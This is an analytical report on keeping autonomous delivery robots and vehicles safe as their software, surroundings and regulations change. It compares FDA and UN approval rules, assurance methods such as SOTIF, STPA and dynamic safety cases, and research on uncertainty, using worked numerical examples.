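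The dates in the AI Act have changed. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Commission later proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly to postpone those rules. That law has entered into force, according to a headline alongside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Companies should check the amended text before relying on the original date.

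### The new model and the self-tuning robot under two regimes

Two of the delivery company's changes show where the FDA's approach differs from the UN's: (c), a new perception model, and (d), a robot that retunes its own controller. The table classifies the robot first as if it were a medical device with a change control plan, and then as if it were a vehicle under No. 185 and No. 156.

| Change | FDA | UN |
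|---|---|---|
| (c) Detector retrained on new images, as planned | The company releases it if it passes the agreed tests | The company goes to the authority before release |
| (c) Detector that needs a new type of sensor | Probably a new submission | The company goes to the authority before release |
| (d) Robot chooses among ten settings tested before approval | Part of the original device | Probably part of the approved system |
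| (d) Robot invents new settings overnight and adopts them | Possible in principle, if the plan sets limits and tests for automatic changes | No clear route to approval |

The FDA judges the tests for a retrained detector before the retrained model exists, whereas a UN authority can review the finished model and its results. The later review should be better informed, but it relies largely on the manufacturer's own evidence.

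Whether self-tuning reopens the robot's approval depends on what the robot changes. Choosing among ten tested settings is like an automatic gearbox changing gear, since the authority could examine everything the robot can do. It could not have examined settings that the robot invents later. The FDA's guidance allows plans to include automatic changes and changes that vary from one device to another, so the company could at least apply for approval of a plan that covers invented settings. It would need to persuade the FDA that an overnight simulation is an adequate test, which would be difficult for settings that control braking. Under the UN rules, the company would first have to establish whether such retuning counts as the learning that the rules assume does not happen.

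### Three layers of assurance, and the search for early warnings

Approval is only one part of keeping a changing product safe. Burton and McDermid divide the work into three layers: the technical system, its operation and its regulation. In the case of the red kerbs, at the technical layer, the robot stops because its map shows a kerb and its camera doesn't. At the operational layer, the company notices a cluster of such stops, reroutes the fleet and retrains the detector. At the regulatory layer, an authority learns of the problem from several companies and adds painted kerbs to the tests it expects.

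The robot has a fraction of a second to respond, the company has days or weeks, and regulators may need years. Each layer also depends on information from the one below. If the company records the stops as "poor light", the authority will never learn about painted kerbs. The European Commission's proposals of October 2026 explicitly link findings in service to corrective action and to review of the approval. With such a link, a change in the streets could reopen an approval even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

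Ideally the authority would receive the finding before anyone is hurt, which requires a reliable leading indicator. The Commission tested some candidates on records from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

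That is a good score, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. Under the common assumption that scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes would also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one alarm in 25,000 would come from a crash.

An authority could still monitor the average and investigate if, for example, the share of flagged driving rose from 20% to 25% after an update, without waiting for the accident figures to change. But before it reopens an approval based on an indicator, a regulator needs to know that a fleet with a worse average this month will have more crashes next month. The study shows only that the indicators can recognise a crash in recorded driving.

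### Should software stay frozen?

The best reason to freeze software is that evidence then applies to the product people use. An authority can repeat a test and expect the same result, and an investigator can reconstruct an accident using the software version involved. A review also gives someone outside the company a chance to find a flaw before it reaches every vehicle.

Manufacturers reply that freezing a product leaves its known faults unfixed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow the development cycles by which companies improve their systems. It wants companies to be able to make small adjustments to the operational design domain without full recertification, and it complains that the UN text sets no time limit for reviewing a safety case. The group still supported adoption of the global regulation.

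Delaying a change for review can itself lead to accidents. In the fleet, accidents at red kerbs rose from about 4 to 73 a year after the city painted its kerbs, or about 1.3 more each week. If a retrained detector would prevent this increase, delaying it 12 weeks for review would allow about 16 more accidents. Suppose the review would catch a hidden flaw that would otherwise cause 100 accidents before anyone found it. The review would then prevent more accidents than the delay allows only if the chance of such a flaw is above 16%. A chance that high seems unlikely for a small retraining with good tests.

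But the calculation holds only if the robots keep using the painted streets during the review. The company could reroute them the same day, and the delay would then reduce deliveries instead of causing injuries. Regulators can make this easier by letting companies reduce speeds or withdraw from streets immediately, and requiring review only for changes that let a product do more. The argument for a quick software release is much stronger when use can't be restricted this way, as with a pacemaker that a patient can't do without.

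The Netherlands has proposed another way to shorten the wait. Under its plan of October 2026, authorities would audit a manufacturer's "AI management system", including how it handles data, tests models and controls changes, instead of reapproving each model update. This would suit a company that releases software every week, but approval would depend much more on the company's procedures and less on tests of the product. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants fewer obstacles to updates, but it argues that regulating a process does not establish a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the people who carry it out.

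Much of this disagreement is about how long to freeze a version, not whether to freeze it. Repeatable evidence requires a version to stay the same while engineers test it and customers use it, but the company can still replace that version a month later. A company that releases fixed versions at intervals can therefore have both the evidence and the corrections.

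## What each method covers, and the uncertainties left over

A company that releases a fixed version of its software every month still has to show that each version is safe, and no single method does this. The table compares the seven methods. The statistics for reusing old evidence have no separate row because they support the dynamic safety case by helping engineers decide how much confidence to keep in a claim after a change.

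| Method | Goal | Parts covered | When it acts | What it assumes stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | No harm from malfunctions | Hardware, software | Before release, and after each change that somebody recognises | The specification, maintenance and pattern of use |
| SOTIF | No harm from shortfalls when nothing is broken | Learned parameters, environment, foreseeable misuse | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | The mix of conditions on the streets |
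| Interaction and security analysis | No harm from combinations of sound parts, or from attacks | Other systems, people, the organisation | Mostly during design; security monitoring continues | The list of controllers and what each can do |
| Human-machine teaming | People can do what the safety case expects of them | People | During design and staffing | Workload, attention and habits |
| Run-time guards | The system stays within a measurable limit | Hardware, software, learned parameters | Within a fraction of a second | The limit, the guard's sensors and a safe state |
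| Dynamic safety cases | The argument stays true of the product in use | Any part with a claim and an indicator | Hours to months after a change | The top-level claim, and the argument's structure between revisions |
| Rules on permitted changes | Outsiders review risky changes | Mostly hardware, software, learned parameters | Before a change; through reports afterwards | The boundary of the product and the accepted level of risk |

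One method often examines what another assumes. For example, SOTIF assumes a stable mix of conditions, which an indicator in a dynamic safety case can track. This is a good reason to combine methods, but some gaps remain. According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), ISO 26262 suits functions that stay the same after production and has no binding process for re-certifying safety claims once vehicles are in the field. The UN rules on software updates only partly close that gap.

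Every row also depends on a decision about what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable, which none of the methods supplies.

The second table runs the seven changes to the robot fleet through these methods.

| Change | Methods that help most | Methods that miss it | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Brakes wear | Functional safety, guards | Rules on permitted changes | Covered: engineers expect the wear, and every stop measures it |
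| (b) Red kerbs | SOTIF, dynamic safety cases, a guard that doesn't rely on colour | Functional safety, rules on modified products | Partly covered: most of the help comes after the first near misses |
| (c) New perception model | SOTIF, dynamic safety cases, rules on permitted changes | Human-machine teaming, unless somebody studies the helpers' new workload | Partly covered: tests compare the models only on conditions that engineers recorded or thought of |
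| (d) Self-tuning controller | Guards, classes of adaptation | Approval rules that assume no learning in use | Covered if the robot chooses among tested settings; partly covered if it invents them |
| (e) More robots per helper | Human-machine teaming, functional safety, dynamic safety cases | Guards, rules on software updates | Partly covered: the methods work, but a staffing decision may not trigger them |
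| (f) Another firm's robots | Interaction analysis, conditional certificates | Functional safety | Partly covered: the other firm must cooperate, and it can change its software overnight |
| (g) New task, new city | All, but only if the company starts again | All, if it reuses the old results | Uncovered: the old argument is about a different task, with different harms |

Only change (a) is fully covered without conditions. Coverage of change (e) would take the least work to improve. The company already has the methods it needs, and could bring them into use with a rule that somebody must check the safety case before any manager alters staffing.

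### A new task in a new city

Suppose the fleet has covered 10 million km without a collision while delivering meals in a flat business district. The company then wins a contract to deliver prescription medicines in a hilly residential district of another city.

When a robot moves to a new district, the people there will behave differently. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports fieldwork on delivery robots in a business district and a residential one. In the business district, hurried pedestrians looking at their phones encountered knee-high robots, which led to abrupt stops and near-collisions. The residential district had more families, cyclists and older adults, and some people blocked the robots for fun. Some robots also stalled at pavement ramps or could not cross a road because the signal cycle was too short for them. A record from the business district contains little evidence about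 how a robot will respond to a child who stands in front of it to see what it will do.

Hills alone would make the record much weaker evidence about the new district. Suppose steep streets made up 1% of the distance driven in the old district and will make up 40% in the new one. The robots have then covered only 100,000 km on steep streets, so engineers can be 95% confident only that the robots collide there less than once per 33,000 km. The overall rate in the new district could be as high as one collision per 83,000 km, compared with one per 3.3 million km in the old district. The 10 million km on record are therefore worth no more than 250,000 km driven in the new district, even if hills are the only difference that matters.

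More driving would fix that problem, but the new task raises another. When a robot carrying a meal gets confused, it is usually safe for it to stop on the pavement and wait for help. If the robot is carrying insulin, waiting can itself cause harm. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day and one in 200 arrives hours late because the robot stopped. If those deliveries are meals, the company refunds 50 customers a day. If they are medicines, and one late delivery in 1,000 leads to serious harm, about 18 patients a year are seriously harmed, and none of them appears in the collision statistics. Letting robots continue in doubtful situations would reduce the delays but increase the risk of collisions, a trade-off that the old safety case did not have to cover.

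The company therefore has to rework each method from its first step. Functional safety now includes the compartment's lock and cooling. In STPA, analysts add a new loss (a patient goes without medicine) and a new controller (the pharmacy). The guard's code may be reusable, but its default of stopping needs a time limit and a plan for what happens next. The safety case's top-level claim also changes, because it covers a given use in a given environment.

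That wording does not specify who must keep the system within its approved use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the system itself must do so by default when no human driver is present, even when an operator tries to misuse it. A robot approved only to deliver meals should refuse an order to deliver insulin, even if it comes from the company's dispatcher.

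### Events outside every model

Starting again would add the new district to the company's models, but the models would still be incomplete. Field monitoring, which SOTIF and dynamic safety cases both use, comes closest to dealing with the remaining gaps. Gansch and Adee would put prevention first, through simpler designs and a narrower operational design domain, because an uncertainty that engineers avoid needs no further measures. For the fleet, prevention might mean staying off streets with unusual kerbs and losing some customers as a result.

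How well monitoring works depends on how the hazards are distributed. Koopman and Widen warn of a "heavy tail", meaning a very large number of hazards that each occur very rarely. Two fleets might each cover 18 million km a year and have one hazardous event per 100,000 km, or about 180 events a year. In the first fleet, ten hazards cause all the events. Each occurs about 18 times a year, so engineers soon see all ten and can fix them. In the second, the events come from 10,000 equally rare hazards, so nearly every event has a new cause, and about 98% of the risk remains even if engineers fix the cause of every event for a year.

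Engineers can also generate scenarios artificially. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 requires synthetic edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the model. A language model might well generate a scenario with painted kerbs, since its training data describe many cities. But even with a language model, engineers cannot show that the list of scenarios is complete.

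No analysis can cover everything that might happen on an open street, even in principle. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises discussions at a 2024 seminar, where participants agreed that "unknown unknowns" are unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world. In practice, the company can still influence how many remain and how much harm they do.

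### Assumptions that no sensor can check

Deriving monitors from the safety argument helps most with assumptions that engineers have written down. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes IEEE 2846, a standard that formalises assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. A camera can check the assumption that pedestrians in an area walk no faster than 2 metres per second, but not the assumption that a pedestrian who looks at the robot has noticed it.

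Zheng and colleagues propose that a perception component should output its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable, along with a label such as "pedestrian". When those conditions fail, it should output "unknown". The planner could then slow down instead of acting as if an uncertain label were correct. However, this assumes that the component estimates its own uncertainty accurately, and the estimate may be wrong in exactly the conditions missing from the training data.

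Practical changes can reduce part of the shortfall. For example, a laser that measures the drop at the kerb lets the system check an assumption that was previously unchecked. Better organisation can also help, since Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that work on run-time assurance generally lacks strong links to verification during design. As a result, the people who write the monitors may never learn of an assumption made in a mathematical proof.

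Other assumptions can't be checked, even in principle, at the moment they matter. Some are about events that didn't happen, such as "the robot would have stopped if a child had run out", and others are about the future, such as "the other robot will wait for 15 seconds". Engineers can stage a hundred such encounters on a test track to support a general claim about robots like this one, but those tests don't check the encounter now taking place.

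### Changes that are acceptable one at a time

Suppose a robot travels at 6 mph and must stop within 2 metres of where it receives a stop command. Its brake pads wear, the security team adds a check that delays braking by 0.15 seconds, and the operations team raises its speed by 13%.

| Condition | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Original robot | 1.2 m |
| Worn pads only (2 m/s² instead of 3 m/s²) | 1.8 m |
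| Security check only | 1.6 m |
| Higher speed only | 1.5 m |
| All three | 2.8 m |

Each change alone passes the 2-metre test, but together they fail it by a wide margin. Adding the three separate increases to the original distance would give only about 2.5 metres. The true figure is higher because weak brakes and delays both add more distance at a higher speed.

Impact analysis comes closest to catching this, provided engineers assess each change against the robot as it is now. If all three teams compare their changes with the original robot instead, each will approve its own. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that companies often handle safety and security work separately, which makes this mistake more likely. The impact assessment in an FDA change control plan covers the planned changes together, but it may leave out wear, staffing and a neighbour's robots.

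Self-adaptation can produce the same effect without any human decision. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, notes that the negative effects of successive adaptations can accumulate until the system drifts away from its goals. Phased rollouts add another risk because different software versions operate at the same time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends a phased rollout because the full effect of a change to a learned component may be hard to determine, but it also requires that different versions interact safely. If the new software makes a robot give way later than the old software does, two of the company's robots running different versions could misjudge each other at a narrow crossing.

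The limit on testing combinations of changes is mainly practical. Seven changes can combine in 120 ways, counting every group of two or more, and each further change roughly doubles the number. When a formula gives the combined effect of the changes, as it does for stopping distance, engineers can calculate the worst combination. For learned components they usually have no such formula and must choose which combinations to test.

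### People who adapt to the robots

Pedestrians change their behaviour as they learn what the robots do. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes how people can learn to go first every time if a vehicle always yields, until the vehicle makes no progress. In the paper's game-theory model, the vehicle avoids this by sometimes making a credible threat to proceed, at a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. The model fitted pedestrians' behaviour well in a test with a real automated vehicle and human participants, but the test had safety constraints, so people may act differently on a real street. A delivery company would also have to justify deliberately accepting a small risk to keep its robots moving.

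Evidence is mixed on whether people already treat automated vehicles differently. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire of 493 people, who said they were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites an observation of real behaviour that found no discernible difference. Observed behaviour is better evidence than stated intentions, but few pedestrians had much experience of driverless vehicles at the time, so the observation can't rule out that people will adapt later.

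As people adapt to a system, they can also stop giving it help that nobody planned for. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research in Tallinn, where passers-by helped robots stuck in the snow early in a rollout. Suppose passers-by free 80 of every 100 stuck robots in the first winter, and the company rescues the other 20. If the novelty wears off and passers-by free only 20 in the second winter, the company has to rescue 80, even if the robots and the snow are the same.

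Human-machine teaming comes closest to covering this problem, but its analyses mostly concern operators and consider their habits only as they are at the time of the analysis. The company can track how pedestrians behave after release, so that part of the problem is practical. It cannot, even in principle, fully predict that behaviour before release, because people respond to what the robots do, and every correction changes what they are responding to.

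### Shifts in goals and accepted risk

A robot fleet can become unacceptable even if its behavior doesn't change. Suppose a city that accepted four robot accidents a year decides to accept only one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below four a year, the company needs nine months without an accident. To show that it is below one a year, the company needs three years, so a nine-month record that was just long enough under the old limit is now a quarter of what it needs.

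Rules on permitted changes come closest here, because a regulator has the authority to set the limit, but a manufacturer can wait a long time to learn what the limit is. Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles* (2026) reported that the British government had published draft safety principles for automated vehicles on 17 June 2026, which still needed another consultation and Parliament's approval.

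*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) proposes that systems treat such preferences during operation as requirements that are uncertain, depend on context and may conflict. The system would negotiate between the people affected, within hard ethical limits. The paper sets out a research programme and leaves the mechanisms for ethical negotiation to future work. By contrast, in a Fraunhofer IKS white paper, Burton and McDermid oppose using systems that change their own goals for safety-related tasks in open settings, because they consider it too uncertain whether the evolving goals would be appropriate.

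The two positions leave some room for compromise. A robot could pass pedestrians at 1 metre in one district and 1.5 metres in another, if people had approved both distances and the conditions for each. It shouldn't reduce the distance to half a metre without their approval. Detecting a shift in a city's expectations is a practical task, but no measurement can establish how much risk people ought to accept.

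### Doubt about the argument itself

Deliberately searching for defeaters, the reasons to doubt a safety argument, is the most effective way to find flaws in the reasoning. Engineers can also estimate how many flaws the search has missed. Suppose two reviewers work separately. The first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first found, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of the total. The total is then about 20, and the two reviewers found 16 between them, so about four remain.

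The estimate depends on the reviewers being independent and on all flaws being about equally easy to find. Two reviewers with the same training tend to find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. If neither reviewer would think of kerb colour, a flaw involving it has no effect on the calculation.

A better mix of reviewers can reduce doubt about whether the safety case is complete, but nothing can remove it, because any argument for completeness would itself need checking, and so would the argument for that check. The company has to stop checking at some point, and it should record why it stopped there so that a later reviewer can reopen the question.

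### What 186 studies examined

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey from November 2026, shows which of these problems attract research. Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software senses and controls a physical process, such as robots, cars and power grids. The researchers searched three databases for studies from 2015 to 2026 and retrieved 2,960 records. They removed 31 duplicates and filtered out 2,519 more, mainly by venue and year. They screened the remaining 410, read 243 in full and kept 163, then added 23 by following citations. They assigned each study to one or more of 16 types of uncertainty, mostly based on its abstract. The table shows eight of these types.

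| Type of uncertainty | Studies | Share of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and specification | 89 | 47.8% |
| Environment | 53 | 28.5% |
| Model | 53 | 28.5% |
| Run-time context | 45 | 24.2% |
| Faults, failures and reliability | 44 | 23.7% |
| Human interaction | 21 | 11.3% |
| Transfer from testing to deployment | 16 | 8.6% |
| Choice of scenarios | 12 | 6.5% |

The survey concludes that human uncertainty is under-represented. It identifies people as a source of uncertainty in 44 studies, about twice as many as it assigns to the human-interaction type. Some counts differ slightly between sections of the paper, but the pattern is clear. The selection of studies probably exaggerates the imbalance, because the list of venues was strong in software engineering and industrial computing and included no journal devoted to human factors. The result still suggests that the engineers who develop assurance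 methods pay relatively little attention to people.

The survey also finds that types of uncertainty tend to occur together. For example, 28 of the 53 studies on the environment also concern safety and specification. The researchers recommend following uncertainty along the whole chain from environment to sensors, model, run-time context and safety claim, instead of treating each as a separate problem. Uncertainty arose at least partly during operation in 150 of the 185 studies that they could classify by timing, which is further reason not to rely on tests before release.

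These paper counts measure how much attention researchers give each topic, not how well existing methods handle it. Faults appear in half as many studies as safety and specification, yet functional safety controls faults better than it controls most other problems on the list. A topic may have few papers because engineers largely solved it long ago, or because nobody has started working on it.

### Are combined methods enough?

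Burton and colleagues want AI-based autonomous systems to reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems, but they expect their combined extensions to close the gaps only partly. A company could build on their work to argue that combined methods may be enough for today's automated driving, at least where the company limits the streets, weather and speeds and has remote staff available. That hope is reasonable, but it goes further than Burton and colleagues' own claim. The company would also have to answer Zheng and colleagues' objection that good results for individual components do not establish that the whole system behaves safely.

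Koopman and Widen think the definition of safety has to change. In their reading, ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that a system that perfectly implements its design intent is safe, and ISO 21448 assumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before release. UL 4600 allows for more uncertainty at release and counts more kinds of loss, but gives whoever writes each safety case considerable freedom to define "safe".

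Under one proposal, a system's safety would be acceptable only if a safety case shows that the system meets all its safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Losses would include harm to society, such as blocked ambulances, and risk would include patterns of losses as well as single events.

One of their hypothetical examples shows why an overall total isn't enough. A city has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Automation halves the total to 50 but doubles pedestrian deaths to 40. Many people would reject this change despite the lower total, and a constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule it out.

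Patterns in incident reports need careful interpretation. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district that is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. The cluster may reflect the number of emergencies more than the robotaxis' behaviour, but residents bear the extra risk in either case.

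STPA already lets analysts list any loss they like, including a delayed ambulance, so engineers could object that they don't need a new definition. Koopman and Widen reply that companies mainly interested in compliance have a strong incentive to read definitions in whatever way costs them least. San Francisco's power cut supports their argument. If harm means only physical injury from the vehicle's own behaviour, the maker of a car that stops at a dark junction could count the stop as a success because it avoided a crash, even if the car is holding up firefighters.

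Koopman and Widen make the stronger case, even for today's automated driving, because combined methods can be sufficient only for the goals that somebody has set. But their definition is harder to apply than the old one, and they present it as the start of a discussion. Somebody has to decide whose constraints count, and constraints can conflict. For example, one might forbid robots to block a narrow pavement while another forbids them to enter the road. A robot that breaks down on a narrow pavement can't satisfy both, so the city will have to decide which takes priority.
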